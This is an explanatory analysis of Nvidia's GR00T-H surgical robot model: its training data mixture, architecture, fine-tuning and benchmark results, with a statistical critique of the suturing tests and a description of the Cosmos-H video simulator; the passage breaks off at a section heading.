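When the model controls a robot, there is no recorded movement to blend in, so the software starts with noise alone. It uses the model to predict a velocity, moves the numbers a short way in that direction, and repeats. If one of the 1,000 numbers starts at −1 and its correct scaled value is 2, the correct velocity is 3. Four equal steps then move the number by 0.75 each, through −0.25, 0.5 and 1.25 to 2.

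Starting from noise also helps the model avoid the midpoint between two good choices, such as moving left or right. Early in the refinement, the model's velocity points towards the middle, but the noise leaves the numbers slightly to one side. If they are to the right, they are more likely to have come from a recording of a movement to the right, so the model moves them further right. Different noise would have produced a movement to the left.

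During training, the diffusion transformer learns to make the 50 steps consistent with one another and with the scene. Its layers alternate between relating the planned movements to one another and relating them to the images and instruction. In GR00T N1.6 it has 32 layers, twice as many as in the previous version.

The robot's own output layer turns the transformer's result into velocities for that robot's movements. After refinement, the software reverses the scaling and adds the relative movements to the instrument's current position. The model can plan again before the robot completes all 50 steps. Nvidia's sample command for running the newer GR00T-H-N1.7 on recorded Versius episodes sets the number of steps to 8.

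### Why each robot set-up has its own output layer

Two robots of the same model can respond differently to the same command because their cables have stretched and worn by different amounts. Cable-driven robots also show *hysteresis*, meaning that an instrument's position depends partly on the direction it came from. Different instruments add further variation.

Suppose two dVRKs each move a needle 10 millimetres, but the one with looser cables records the movement as 11 millimetres. A shared output layer that could not distinguish the machines would learn to output about 10.5 millimetres for both. The needle would go half a millimetre too far on the first machine and stop almost half a millimetre short on the one with looser cables. With separate output layers, the model can learn to output 10 for the first and 11 for the second, while the rest of the network learns from both.

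Nelson and colleagues therefore assigned output layers to robot set-ups instead of robot models. For example, the dVRKs at Stanford, Turin and Óbuda University each have their own layer. This is why Nvidia can say GR00T-H covers 16 platforms while its model card lists seven types of robot.

Recordings from different machines are not always separated. All the Versius recordings share one set-up, although operations on hundreds of patients almost certainly involved more than one robot. The main Johns Hopkins group is labelled dVRK-Si, but it also includes needle and tissue-lifting recordings that the dataset inventory lists under the older dVRK. The output layers for these groups must either learn a compromise between machines or use differences in the images to tell the machines apart.

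If cable wear matters as much as Nelson and colleagues suggest, an output layer could also become less accurate as its robot ages. A hospital might then have to record new demonstrations and retrain the layer periodically, or whenever a technician replaces the cables.

### The surgical recordings in the training mixture

Nelson and colleagues trained GR00T-H on 601 of Open-H's 780 hours, drawn from 58 of its datasets. They used only recordings of surgical tasks on physical robots, and left ultrasound, flexible endoscopy and simulation for later work. Nvidia's model card nevertheless lists robotic ultrasound as an intended research use. A developer using GR00T-H for ultrasound would have to teach it almost everything about the task during fine-tuning.

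The mixture also omits surgical recordings from Virtual Incision's MIRA and Moon Surgical's Maestro, the mock gallbladder removals from CRCD, and the University of California San Diego's 299 failed attempts to pull tissue aside. Leaving out the failed attempts makes sense because a policy that copies its examples would learn to repeat them.

Versius recordings make up 83% of the 601 hours. Nelson and colleagues limited Versius to 20% of the training examples so that one robot and a few operations wouldn't dominate, and its final share was 19.2%. The table groups the training mixture by source, with approximate hours from the inventory.

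| Recordings | Hours | Share of hours | Share of training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versius | 497 | 83% | 19.2% |
| Johns Hopkins, mostly dVRK-Si | 52 | 9% | 40.3% |
| dVRKs at six other universities | 38 | 6% | 29.2% |
| Rob Surgical's BiTrack | 9 | 2% | 7.2% |
| Torin | 6 | 1% | 3.7% |
| UR5e at TU Dresden | Under 1 | Under 1% | 0.3% |

The cap greatly increases the weight of the smaller collections. About 104 of the 601 hours come from robots other than the Versius, and they supply 80.8% of the examples. For each hour of recording, the ratio between the other robots and the Versius is:

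(0.808 / 104) ÷ (0.192 / 497) ≈ 20

An hour from another robot therefore appears in training about twenty times as often as an hour from the Versius.

Nelson and colleagues sampled the datasets other than the Versius data "proportionally to their size". The shares in the mixture show that size mostly means the number of images, not hours. The SurgSync recordings, at ten images a second, get about a third as many examples per hour as SutureBot, at 30. Under the same rule without a cap, the Versius would have supplied about 90% of the examples, because its video has 60 images a second.

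With the cap, the dVRK and dVRK-Si supply more than two thirds of GR00T-H's training examples, and Johns Hopkins alone supplies 40%. Operations on patients account for 83% of the hours but only about 26% of the examples, nearly all from the Versius and BiTrack. Most of the examples therefore show laboratory tasks on silicone or animal tissue.

Capping the Versius data is reasonable for a model that researchers will test mainly on dVRKs. The laboratory recordings also have clear instructions for short tasks, while the Versius operations come in one-minute clips that may start or end in the middle of an action. But the cap makes GR00T-H weak evidence of what a policy can learn from 500 hours of real surgery. Nelson and colleagues do not report a comparison with a higher cap or with no Versius data, so the contribution of CMR's recordings is unknown.

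SutureBot appears in the mixture twice, once in the main Johns Hopkins group and once in a "monocular" set-up, probably to train the model to work from the endoscope alone. If the software drew images evenly within each group, SutureBot supplied about 7% of all examples, or nearly 5 million. Each SutureBot image would have appeared about nine times, and most Versius images not at all. Unlike the general model it started from, GR00T-H had therefore already been trained on a good deal of SutureBot data before researchers fine-tuned it for the SutureBot test.

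### The training run and the hidden robot position

The final training run had 65,000 steps. Each step adjusted the model's parameters using a batch of 1,024 examples, for a total of about 66.6 million examples. The run took a day and a half on 32 Nvidia A100 processors.

The total is about seven examples per second of Versius video and 143 per second of video from the other robots. Seven examples still cover most of what happens in a second of surgery, since consecutive images at 60 a second are nearly identical. The cap therefore reduced repetition much more than it reduced the variety of operations in GR00T-H's training data.

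The surgical training was much smaller than the general training before it. GR00T N1.6 had already trained for 300,000 steps with 16,384 examples each, about 74 times as many examples as Open-H provided. In the general stage, Nvidia trained only the top four layers of the vision-language network, but in the surgical stage, Nelson and colleagues trained every layer. They needed to do this because endoscope images of wet tissue look very different from pictures of kitchens and warehouses.

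The software also altered the images at random so that the model would not depend on one camera position or level of light. It cropped each picture to 95% of its size, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, varied the colours and blanked out patches. It changed hue much less than brightness, contrast or saturation, which is sensible because surgeons can use colour to identify tissue or see whether it is bleeding. It hid some camera views, at a rate of 25%, which should help if a camera gets dirty or a robot has fewer cameras.

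The most unusual setting is a "state dropout" of 100%. The *state* is the robot's own measurement of where its instruments are and how far their jaws are open. Developers often use dropout to hide part of a model's input at random, so that the model learns not to rely on it too heavily. A setting of 100% hides the state every time, so GR00T-H's network for reading the state never received real readings during this training. The model had to learn where the instruments were from the images alone.

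Nelson and colleagues do not explain the setting, but there are two likely reasons for it. Cable-driven robots report their positions unreliably, and a model can use the state as a shortcut. If the needle lay in roughly the same place in most demonstrations, a policy could learn to close the gripper whenever it reached a certain position, and would miss when the needle was somewhere else. Nvidia had already found that GR00T N1.6 overfitted easily, meaning that it memorised its training examples too closely, and recommended restricting its use of the state, which GR00T-H does as far as possible.

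The drawback is that the model loses some useful information. When another instrument blocks the view, a robot's reading of its jaw angle might show that the jaws have closed on a needle. If an instrument leaves the picture, GR00T-H cannot tell where it is. With a single endoscope image, it must also estimate the distance to the tissue from clues such as size, shadow and focus.

The robot's reported position still matters outside the model. During training, the software used it to calculate the relative movements the model had to predict. When the model runs, the robot needs it to convert each relative movement into a target, so a reading that drifts during the movement can still cause errors.

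Choosing the best version of the model was harder than running the training. Nvidia set aside 2% of the recordings to check the model's predictions, but Nelson and colleagues warn that such checks poorly predict whether a policy will complete a task. A policy can predict every recorded movement fairly well and still fail once its own small errors build up. The team therefore screened versions in a simulator before testing the most promising ones on robots.

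### Fine-tuning for one robot and one task

Nelson and colleagues recommend fine-tuning GR00T-H on demonstrations of each new task, and they did this for all their own tests. During fine-tuning, they leave the vision-language network's parameters, about two billion, as they were after training on Open-H and update only the parts of the model that produce movements.

Freezing the vision-language network preserves what it learned about surgical images. If it were trained on a few hours of one task, with the same silicone pad and lighting throughout, it could adapt to them so closely that it did worse elsewhere. Freezing also reduces the compute needed for training. But a frozen network can't adapt to anything new, such as a type of camera that Open-H does not include. A laboratory with plenty of recordings from such a camera might do better by training the whole model.

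A robot outside the training mixture also needs a new output layer, which has to learn that robot's movements from the fine-tuning demonstrations alone. The MIRA is one such robot, and Nelson and colleagues had only 22 minutes of recordings for it.

Fine-tuning can be much shorter than the surgical training. Nvidia's example for GR00T-H-N1.7 uses eight processors and runs for 20,000 steps of 32 examples each. That is 640,000 examples, about 1% of the number in the Open-H run.

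Nvidia found that when GR00T N1.6 had few demonstrations, using relative movements made it more likely to accumulate errors and less able to correct them. For policies that do badly on a real robot, Nvidia recommends DAgger. The policy attempts the task, a person provides the correct movements for the situations it gets into, and the developer adds these examples to the training data. In surgery, if the gripper was about to miss the needle, the operator could take over and demonstrate the recovery. SutureBot's demonstrations that start from a failure serve a similar purpose, but the operators chose those failures before seeing which ones the policy would make.

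### GR00T-H-N1.7 and the next general model

GR00T-H-N1.7, the commercially usable version from June 2026, has the same size, general design and Open-H training data as the first version but starts from a newer general model, GR00T N1.7.

The main change inside the model is a different vision-language network, Cosmos-Reason2-2B, which uses the design of the open model Qwen3-VL. GR00T N1.7 also had many more hours of general training. Nvidia reports about 32,000 hours of robot demonstrations and first-person human video, plus 8,000 hours of simulation, and says the robots' dexterity improved steadily with more human video.

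Nvidia reports that the new general model improved on GR00T N1.6 by 10% and 61% on two tests from DROID, a benchmark for handling everyday objects. These results suggest a better starting point for GR00T-H-N1.7, but they may not carry over to surgery. Some skills, such as approaching an object from a useful angle, apply to both human hands and surgical instruments. But a hand has five fingers and a sense of touch, while most surgical instruments have two rigid jaws and pivot at a small incision.

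Nvidia has already updated its general models again. It introduced GR00T 2, which Docca (2026) describes in *Practice Makes Precise*, at a robotics conference in Austin on 9 November 2026. GR00T 2 is a *world action model*, which predicts future camera images and the robot's movements together. Video without recorded movements can help train the image predictions, so Nvidia was able to use far more of it. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天* (易, 2026) gives the totals as 403,000 hours of first-person human video, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperated robots.

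In a test on 72 tasks with real robots, adding more human video raised the model's average progress through a task from 50% to 70%. On 50 tasks that were new to the robot, GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstrations and 95% of the time with five per task. Nvidia planned to release the model and its code in December.

This approach could suit surgery because hospitals have far more video than movement data. A surgical version could learn how tissue moves and bleeds from large video archives of ordinary operations, including operations performed with robots whose makers do not share movement data. It would still need some movement data from the robot it would control, as GR00T 2 does.

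## How well GR00T-H performs

GR00T-H did better than the policies its developers tested it against, but it completed only 5 of 20 sutures on a silicone pad. On pork belly, it succeeded in 64% of attempts at individual steps, but the developers did not test it on all the steps in a row.

Nelson and colleagues compared GR00T-H with three other policies. GR00T-N1.6 is the general model they started from, so its results should show what training on Open-H added. ACT is the small model that performed best in the original SutureBot tests in 2025. LingBot-VA is a world action model, like GR00T 2. All four policies trained on recordings of the task before the tests.

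### Whole sutures on a silicone pad

The main test used a dVRK-Si with SutureBot's pad and needle. Each policy had to pick up the needle, pass it to the other gripper, drive it through the pad, pull it out and tie a knot. An attempt ended at the first failure.

The team tested GR00T-H, GR00T-N1.6 and ACT once each with the robot, pad and needle in the same position before changing the setup. This made the comparison between them fair, because a difficult position counted against all three. The team tested LingBot-VA in a separate session and tried to give it a similar range of positions.

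GR00T-H completed the needle pick-up and handover in all 20 attempts, compared with 16 for GR00T-N1.6 and 12 for LingBot-VA. The gap widened when the needle had to go through the pad.

| Policy | Needle through the pad | Whole suture | p-value for needle | p-value for whole suture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-H | 12/20 | 5/20 | | |
| ACT | 4/20 | 0/20 | 0.022 | 0.047 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 4/20 | 0/20 | 0.022 | 0.047 |
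| LingBot-VA | 1/20 | 0/20 | 0.0004 | 0.047 |

The p-values compare each policy with GR00T-H. They come from Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the two policies were equally good. For whole sutures, there were five successes in 40 attempts. If chance alone decided which attempts succeeded, the probability that all five would be GR00T-H's is:

C(20, 5) / C(40, 5) = 15,504 / 658,008 ≈ 0.024

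Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The other policy could equally have had all five successes, so the two-sided p-value is twice as large, or 0.047.

That is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but GR00T-H was compared with three rivals, and each extra comparison raises the chance of a lucky result. Nelson and colleagues adjust for this in their other experiments with the Holm–Bonferroni correction. They give no p-value for whole sutures, but the same correction would raise this one to 0.14.

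A paired test, which uses only the matched positions where one policy succeeded and the other failed, does not give stronger evidence for GR00T-H. There were five such positions in the comparison with ACT and five in the comparison with GR00T-N1.6, and GR00T-H succeeded at all of them. Each comparison therefore has a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, before any correction.

The evidence that GR00T-H does better is stronger for driving the needle through the pad. All three p-values stay below 0.05 after correction, although those for the comparisons with ACT and GR00T-N1.6 are barely below it, at 0.045. Choosing this stage after seeing the results also makes the test a little too likely to find a difference. GR00T-H is probably the best of the four at suturing, but its true completion rate could be from about 9% to 49%.

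ACT completed 3 of 10 sutures in the original SutureBot tests in 2025, and chance alone would rarely produce a drop from that to 0 of 20 (p ≈ 0.03). Nelson and colleagues attribute the drop to worn instruments and replacement cameras, and suggest that training on Open-H made GR00T-H more resilient to such changes. That may be true, but they did not test GR00T-H on the hardware in its earlier condition, so its performance could have declined too. GR00T-H's 25% is also no better than ACT's original 30%.

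### LingBot-VA

LingBot-VA, which is built on the video-generation model Wan2.2-5B, predicts how the scene will look over the next moments and works out the movements that would produce those images. To make the suturing version, Nelson and colleagues trained LingBot-VA on 50 hours of Johns Hopkins recordings from Open-H and then on SutureBot. This version takes images from three cameras and plans 48 movements at a time, covering 1.6 seconds.

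LingBot-VA's poor result shows that some surgical training does not guarantee good suturing, but it is weak evidence about world action models in general. LingBot-VA was trained on about a twelfth as many hours of surgical recordings as GR00T-H, and Nelson and colleagues had not yet explored many settings, such as how much past input the model keeps and how often it predicts a new image.

*Surgical WAM* reports better results for a model of the same kind, though only in simulation. Across four tasks on a simulated dVRK, the model succeeded 63.5% of the time without earlier training on surgical video and 77.8% with it. On peg transfer, the success rate rose by 20 percentage points.

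### A new wound and new lighting

Nelson and colleagues next used a wound shape absent from the training data and replaced the endoscope's light with external lamps. Since complete sutures were rare even in familiar conditions, they scored three parts of the task separately.

| Policy | Pick up and hand over | Drive through and pull out | Tie knot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-H | 70% | 42.5% | 50% | 54% |
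| GR00T-N1.6 | 40% | 5% | 45% | 30% |
| ACT | 15% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

The paper gives the number of attempts per part as 10 in the main text and 20 in the chart caption. Ten pass-or-fail attempts cannot produce a rate of 15% or 45%, so 20 is more likely. But 42.5% of 20 is 8.5 successes, which is also impossible. The team may have scored driving the needle and pulling it out separately, with 17 successes out of 40.

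The discrepancy affects how much confidence the result deserves. The p-value for the difference between GR00T-H and GR00T-N1.6 is about 0.02 if each policy made 60 attempts in total, but about 0.12 if each made 30.

Nelson and colleagues say that training on Open-H may make the model more robust. GR00T-H clearly had the highest success rate in the new conditions, but it also had the highest in familiar ones. On the same three parts of the task, its average success rate fell by about a quarter, from 73% in familiar conditions to 54% in new ones, while GR00T-N1.6's fell by about a fifth, from 37% to 30%. Training on Open-H seems to have made the model better at suturing but no less sensitive to a change of scene.

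ACT fell from 50% to 5%. GR00T-N1.6 kept most of its performance despite having no surgical training before fine-tuning, so the general training that both GR00T models share probably did more than Open-H to preserve their performance.

### A third of the fine-tuning data

A hospital or laboratory that wants to use GR00T-H for a new task has to record demonstrations of it, so it matters how many are needed. Nelson and colleagues compared policies trained on all six hours of SutureBot demonstrations with ones trained on about two hours. Both sets of demonstrations had the same mix of tasks and the same proportion of recoveries from failure. Each policy made ten attempts at each of the three parts.

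| Policy | About 2 hours of demonstrations | About 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T-H | 14/30 | 22/30 |
| ACT | 14/30 | 15/30 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 6/30 | 11/30 |

GR00T-H did about as well with two hours of recordings as ACT did with six, which is the basis for the claim that Open-H reduces the need for new recordings. The two models tied with limited data, although the paper says GR00T-H consistently beat ACT in that setting.

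When the models are trained on all six hours of demonstrations, GR00T-H's lead over GR00T-N1.6 is convincing (p ≈ 0.009 before correction), but its lead over ACT could still be due to chance (p ≈ 0.11). The extra demonstrations gave GR00T-H eight more successes but ACT only one. This is consistent with larger models making better use of more data, though 30 attempts are too few to be sure.

A more serious flaw in the experiment is that GR00T-H had already trained on about 4.8 hours of SutureBot recordings, as part of Open-H, before fine-tuning. The "two-hour" version had therefore trained on much more than two hours of the benchmark, while ACT and GR00T-N1.6 had not. A hospital teaching GR00T-H a task missing from Open-H would not have this advantage. The experiment shows that GR00T-H can be fine-tuned quickly on a familiar task, but not how many recordings a new task would need.

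### Three robots

Nelson and colleagues also compared GR00T-H with GR00T-N1.6 on three robots:

- On the dVRK-Si, the policies performed the three parts of the SutureBot task after training on six hours of demonstrations.
- On CMR Surgical's Versius, they did peg transfer after 5.2 hours. The team scored picking up a block, passing it between instruments and placing it on a peg.
- On Virtual Incision's MIRA, they picked up a needle after only 22 minutes.

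GR00T-H did better on every robot, and the difference in the overall average was statistically significant (p < 0.001). That p-value does not establish a gain on each robot, and the paper shows the rates for individual robots only in a chart. The dVRK-Si alone contributed a large difference, with 22 successes against 11 if these are the same trials as in the data experiment. The comparison did not include ACT, so it does not show whether a small model trained from scratch would have done as well on the Versius or MIRA.

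The Versius result has the same weakness as the SutureBot results. Unless CMR made new recordings for the test, GR00T-H had already trained on some of the demonstrations later used to fine-tune it. Open-H has about 11.3 hours of Versius peg transfer, and GR00T-H had trained on about 7.8 of them. That leaves about 3.5 hours, less than the 5.2 hours in the fine-tuning set.

The MIRA result is more persuasive because GR00T-H's advantage must have come from something it learned on other robots. It had never trained on a MIRA recording before both models received the same 22 minutes. The arms, instruments and camera were new to it, though the task was not, since Open-H has many examples of other robots picking up needles. A single short task on one robot is limited evidence, but it is the best in the paper that surgical skill can transfer to a new robot.

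### Twenty-nine steps on pork belly

The test closest to surgery used pork belly with the skin on. Nelson and colleagues divided a suture into 29 steps, from picking up the needle to cutting the thread, and GR00T-H attempted each one ten times. It succeeded in 64% of attempts, or about 186 of 290. The paper's text gives success rates for 18 of the steps.

| Step | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Pick up the needle | 10 |
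| Hand over the needle (three steps) | 9, 10, 9 |
| Set down the needle | 10 |
| Tie the knot (three steps) | 10, 10, 10 |
| Wrap the thread (three steps) | 8, 4, 8 |
| Grab the thread's tail (three steps) | 5, 6, 3 |
| Readjust | 4 |
| Open the wound | 4 |
| Cut the thread (two steps) | 2, 3 |

GR00T-H was very reliable at some steps, even on real tissue. Cutting was its worst skill, perhaps because it requires a quick, precise movement. Nelson and colleagues conclude that most failures occur in a few kinds of step, and that more recordings of those steps could improve performance.

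The problem seems to be broader. The 18 rates add up to 125 successes in 180 attempts, which leaves about 61 in 110 for the other 11 steps. Those 11 steps therefore average about 55%, below the overall average, and account for almost half of all failures.

An average of 64% per step also does not mean that GR00T-H would complete 64% of sutures. If the steps are independent, so that success at one does not affect the next, the probability of completing several in a row is the product of their rates. For the ten weakest in the table, this is:

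0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 ≈ 0.00022

That is about 1 in 4,500, before counting the other 19 steps. Including them would lower the chance to less than 1 in 3 million, even in the most favourable case, where the 11 steps without published rates all have the same rate. To complete half of 29-step sutures, a policy would need to succeed about 97.6% of the time at each step.

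On the silicone pad, GR00T-H averaged a 73% success rate across the three parts of the suturing task. If the parts were independent, multiplying their rates would give at most 39% for a whole suture. The actual rate was 25%, though with 20 attempts the difference could be chance. The parts are also unlikely to be fully independent. A good grip on the needle can help with several later steps, which would make complete sutures more common than the calculation suggests, while a poor but successful step can leave the thread in an awkward place for the next.

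Retries would help much more. If GR00T-H could try each of the ten weak steps twice, with the same chance of success each time, it would still complete all ten only about 1.4% of the time. It also couldn't retry after some failures, such as tearing the wound edge or cutting the thread too short.

The pork belly suture results show what GR00T-H can do on tissue after fine-tuning, but not whether Open-H helped, because none of the other policies attempted the suture.

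### Picking up needles and cutting on animal tissue

Chen and colleagues provide some of the missing comparisons in their August 2026 study. They tested GR00T-H, ACT and π0 on a dVRK-Si, using the needle pick-up described earlier and a cutting task. In the cutting task, the robot had to cut a duct or artery near the gallbladder, after someone had placed clips on it, without injuring anything else. An attempt failed if it took more than 40 seconds or seemed likely to damage the tissue.

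The researchers first trained each policy only on artificial models, with 500 demonstrations for the needle task and 700 for cutting. They then added an equal number of surgical video clips with estimated movements. The table combines the results for the two kinds of tissue in each task.

| Training and test | GR00T-H | ACT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle: artificial model only, tested on the model | 19/20 | 17/20 | 12/20 |
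| Needle: artificial model only, tested on tissue | 12/40 | 2/40 | 3/40 |
| Needle: clips added, tested on tissue | 17/40 | 14/40 | 6/40 |
| Cutting: artificial model only, tested on the model | 16/20 | 16/20 | 10/20 |
| Cutting: artificial model only, tested on tissue | 9/40 | 6/40 | 2/40 |
| Cutting: clips added, tested on tissue | 21/40 | 24/40 | 11/40 |

When the policies had learned the needle task only on a silicone pad, GR00T-H did far better than ACT on tissue (p ≈ 0.006). Its Open-H training data included plenty of real tissue, and some of that training evidently carried over. But GR00T-H still succeeded in only 12 of 40 attempts, and it had little advantage over ACT in the cutting task.

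With 500 clips for the needle and 700 for cutting, ACT almost caught up with GR00T-H on one task and slightly overtook it on the other. For a laboratory with one task in mind, a modest number of well-chosen clips may therefore help about as much as starting from a model trained on 601 hours of surgery. The advantage of GR00T-H is that its surgical training is already done, so it can help before a laboratory has found or labelled any clips.

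The clips used for the cutting task came from ImitateCholec, the Johns Hopkins gallbladder dataset. GR00T-H had probably already trained on most of that dataset, with measured movements instead of estimates. Yet after fine-tuning on an artificial gallbladder, it succeeded only 4 times in 20 on normally arranged tissue. With the clips added to its fine-tuning data, it succeeded 11 times. The earlier training either did not teach GR00T-H enough about this cut or lost much of its effect during fine-tuning. A laboratory should probably include some real tissue in its fine-tuning data even if Open-H already covers the procedure.

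Chen and colleagues suggest that the clips helped GR00T-H less than they helped ACT because GR00T-H already had surgical training. Another possible reason is that they froze GR00T-H's vision-language network during fine-tuning, so it could not adapt to the new images as freely as ACT could.

The policies also did better when they were given the needle's centre and direction, which software found in the first image. With this information and the clips, GR00T-H picked up the needle from tissue in 23 of 40 attempts and ACT in 21.

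Policies trained only on artificial models often misjudged the target's location or distance. In the cutting task, some approached the wrong duct or vessel. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem on a very different robot, where depth errors spoiled 20% to 35% of attempts to grasp a suture thread. GR00T-H works from a single endoscope view, so more training may not fully solve this problem.

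Chen and colleagues did not test GR00T-N1.6, so their study cannot separate the effect of Open-H from that of GR00T-H's general training. The study is also not an independent check, because several of the researchers, including Nelson, Haworth, Huver and Krieger, worked on GR00T-H.

### Tests by others and later policies

In *surgdex-needlereach-e8*, an outside developer, spidysense1337, fine-tuned the newer GR00T-H-N1.7 to move a simulated dVRK instrument to a needle without grasping it. The instrument reached the target in 21 of 25 attempts but had moved away by the end of each one.

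The developer traces this to the training recordings, which stopped three steps after the instrument arrived. They contained few examples of the instrument staying at the target, so it drifted back towards its starting point. An earlier version was trained on recordings in which the instrument was motionless for about two thirds of each recording. That version learned to make movements that were too small, so it never reached the target.

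This task was very simple, and there was no comparison with GR00T N1.7, the general model GR00T-H is built on, so the experiment doesn't show whether Open-H helped. But it shows that the result can depend strongly on a mundane choice, such as where a recording ends, even when the model has already trained on hundreds of hours of surgery.

*Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (August 2026) gives results for other policies. It reports 600 trials on a real robot, with five policies and six subtasks. The paper's own policy completed 60% of attempts to reach a needle, pick it up and grasp it again. After reaching the needle, it succeeded in picking it up 90% of the time, compared with 85% for π0.5, a newer version of π0, fine-tuned on the same demonstrations.

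These figures are not directly comparable with GR00T-H's because the robots, needles and rules differed. But they suggest that general models have improved at surgical tasks since π0 and GR00T-N1 did badly on SutureBot in 2025. A fair test of Open-H's value should therefore include current general models as well as GR00T-N1.6.

### How much of the improvement came from Open-H

GR00T-H beat GR00T-N1.6 in every comparison Nelson and colleagues made. The two models have the same design, so the extra training on Open-H almost certainly caused much of the difference. It is less clear whether the improvement depended on the size and variety of Open-H or came from only a small part of it.

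The main difficulty is that the training data overlapped with the tests. The post-training mixture included SutureBot recordings, and about 40% of all the training examples came from Johns Hopkins, where the dVRK-Si tests took place. GR00T-H might have done just as well on those tests with the Johns Hopkins recordings alone. That would fit the earlier finding that extra training on gallbladder removal did not help π0 with suturing.

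LingBot-VA was trained on Johns Hopkins recordings alone, but its design and earlier training differ too much from GR00T-H's for a comparison to isolate the effect of the other groups' data. Measuring that effect would require training a second GR00T-H without their data.

The way Nelson and colleagues developed GR00T-H may also have favoured it. They chose its settings using robot tests and a simulator trained on SutureBot, and they do not report a similar search for the other policies. Their standard fine-tuning method also freezes the vision-language network. If they used it for GR00T-N1.6, as seems likely, that model's vision-language network was never adapted to endoscope images. Training all of GR00T-N1.6 on SutureBot might have closed part of the gap without any other surgical data.

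The MIRA result is the best evidence of a broader benefit, because overlap with that robot's data cannot explain the improvement. Chen and colleagues' needle results on tissue also suggest a broader benefit, since GR00T-H did much better than ACT after both had the same fine-tuning on silicone. But neither result shows which recordings helped, and the Johns Hopkins data include both needles and animal tissue.

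No experiment trained GR00T-H without the Versius recordings, so their contribution is still unknown. The only test on a Versius used peg transfer, which was also in the training data, and none of the tests involved the operations that make up almost all of CMR's recordings. GR00T-H may have learned a great deal about tissue from the 489 hours of real surgery, but it might suture equally well without them.

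Nvidia could find out by repeating the training without SutureBot, without the rest of the Johns Hopkins data, and without the Versius data. Testing the models on a robot would be harder than training them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the suture completion rate from 25% to 10%, a team would need about 100 attempts with each model, five times as many as Nelson and colleagues made.

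## Simulators learned from surgical recordings

Testing a policy on a surgical robot is slow because someone has to reset the needle, thread and instruments after every attempt. With a simulator, a developer can run most attempts on a computer and save the robot for the most promising policies. Nvidia has used Open-H to train several simulators, beginning with Cosmos-H.

Most earlier surgical simulators compute physics. A programmer describes the shape of each object and properties such as the stiffness of the tissue. The software then calculates the forces between the objects, moves everything a tiny step forward in time and draws the result. ORBIT-Surgical, for example, divides soft tissue into small elements and calculates how each one pulls on its neighbours. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson et al., 2025) points out that programmers must specify the properties of every material, and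 that even advanced simulators do not model complex tissue realistically.

The simulators trained on Open-H are world models, which predict video based on what they learned from the recordings, so nobody has to specify the stiffness of a gallbladder. A physics simulator can provide the needle's exact position and the force on the tissue at any moment, but a world model outputs only video, so a person or another program has to judge from it whether a suture worked.

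### How the Cosmos-H simulator generates video

Nvidia and its partners built the Cosmos-H simulator by fine-tuning Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a general video model with two billion parameters. It generates video in rounds:

1. A compression network turns one endoscope image into a smaller grid of numbers.
2. Software converts the robot's next 12 movements into a common format.
3. The model starts with random numbers in place of the future video and refines them, guided by the image and the movements. GR00T-H plans movements in a similar way.
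4. The compression network turns the refined numbers back into 12 new frames.
5. The last of these frames becomes the starting image for the next round.

The video has ten frames for each second of surgery, so a round covers 1.2 seconds and a minute of suturing takes 50 rounds. Any mistake in the last frame of a round carries over to the next. That frame is also the model's only record of the past. If a gripper hides the needle in that frame, the model has no information about where the needle was. A single still image also doesn't show which way the tissue was moving.

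The common format has 44 numbers per movement. A dVRK with two instruments needs only 20, so the software sets the other 24 to zero. The Versius uses more than 20 because its console also sends signals for electrical energy and the thumbsticks. Padding with zeros lets one model accept movements from every robot without a separate input layer for each.

Nelson and colleagues trained the simulator on 32 of Open-H's datasets. They count nine robots, which probably correspond to the nine rows of this table.

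| Source of recordings | Share of training examples |
|---|---|
| Versius, four kinds of operation | 50% |
| Johns Hopkins, mostly dVRK-Si | 26.9% |
| Stanford, dVRK-Si | 8.0% |
| Imperial College London, dVRK | 5.0% |
| Turin, dVRK | 3.5% |
| University of California San Diego, dVRK | 2.9% |
| University of California, Berkeley, dVRK | 2.0% |
| Torin | 1.7% |
| Moon Surgical's Maestro | 0.1% |

The simulator was trained on recordings from only five robot models: the Versius, dVRK, dVRK-Si, Torin and Maestro. The Versius recordings play a much larger role than in GR00T-H, where they supplied 19% of the examples. The simulator's training therefore included far more footage of real operations, split equally between gallbladder removal, prostatectomy, hysterectomy and hernia repair. Training used 64 A100 processors and about 43 million short clips, each with one starting frame and 12 frames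 to predict.

### Seven seconds of video against the real thing

Nelson and colleagues tested the simulator by giving it the first image and the recorded movements from episodes kept out of training. They compared the generated video with the real one, frame by frame, for 72 frames (about seven seconds). The test covered two episodes from each of 25 datasets. The other seven had no test episodes long enough. The simulator generated each episode three times from different random numbers.

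The generated video stayed closer to the original on the benchtop, where the lighting is controlled and the background doesn't move. Scenes with tissue were less accurate from the start, and the three versions of each scene differed more from one another. Tissue stretches, reflects light and disappears behind instruments, which makes the next image harder to predict. Only seven of the 25 datasets showed tissue, so the tissue results come from at most 14 episodes.

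One of the two measures was the mean absolute error, called L1. If p_i is the brightness of pixel *i* in the real frame, q_i is its brightness in the generated frame, and both range from 0 to 1, then for a frame with *N* pixels:

L1 = (1/N) Σ |p_i − q_i|

The other measure, structural similarity, compares patterns of light and dark in small areas of the two frames. Both measures average over the whole picture, but the most important objects in surgery are often very small.

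If a simulator leaves out a needle that covers 300 of a frame's 147,456 pixels, and each of those pixels is wrong by 0.5, the frame's average error rises by only 0.001. Making the whole picture 5% too bright would raise the error by 0.05, about 50 times as much, even though every object would still be in the right place. A low error therefore does not show that the jaws are around the needle rather than beside it.

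Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure shows whether the instruments are in the right position or whether the tissue responds plausibly. They also tried comparing the outlines and centres of the instruments in the real and generated videos. This looked promising on some robots but was not reliable across all of them.

The test episodes were also easier than the simulator's intended use. Most Open-H recordings show successful work, so the test mainly repeated movements that had gone well. A policy under development will make many bad movements, and a simulator trained almost entirely on successes may show the gripper lifting a needle that it missed. The training mixture contains no dataset labelled as failures.

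### Do simulated results match real ones?

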